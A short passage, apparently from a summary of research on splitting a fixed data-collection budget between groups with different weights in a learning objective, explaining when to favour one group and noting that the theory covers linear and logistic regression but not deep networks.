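They also worked out how to divide a fixed data-collection budget between the groups. If the groups are similar, the group with more weight in the objective and more variable inputs should get more of the samples. If the relationship between inputs and outcomes differs greatly between the groups and the planner does not know how the inputs are distributed, the split should be closer to equal, even when λ gives one group more weight. The theory covers linear regression and extends to models such as logistic regression, but it does not cover deep networks.
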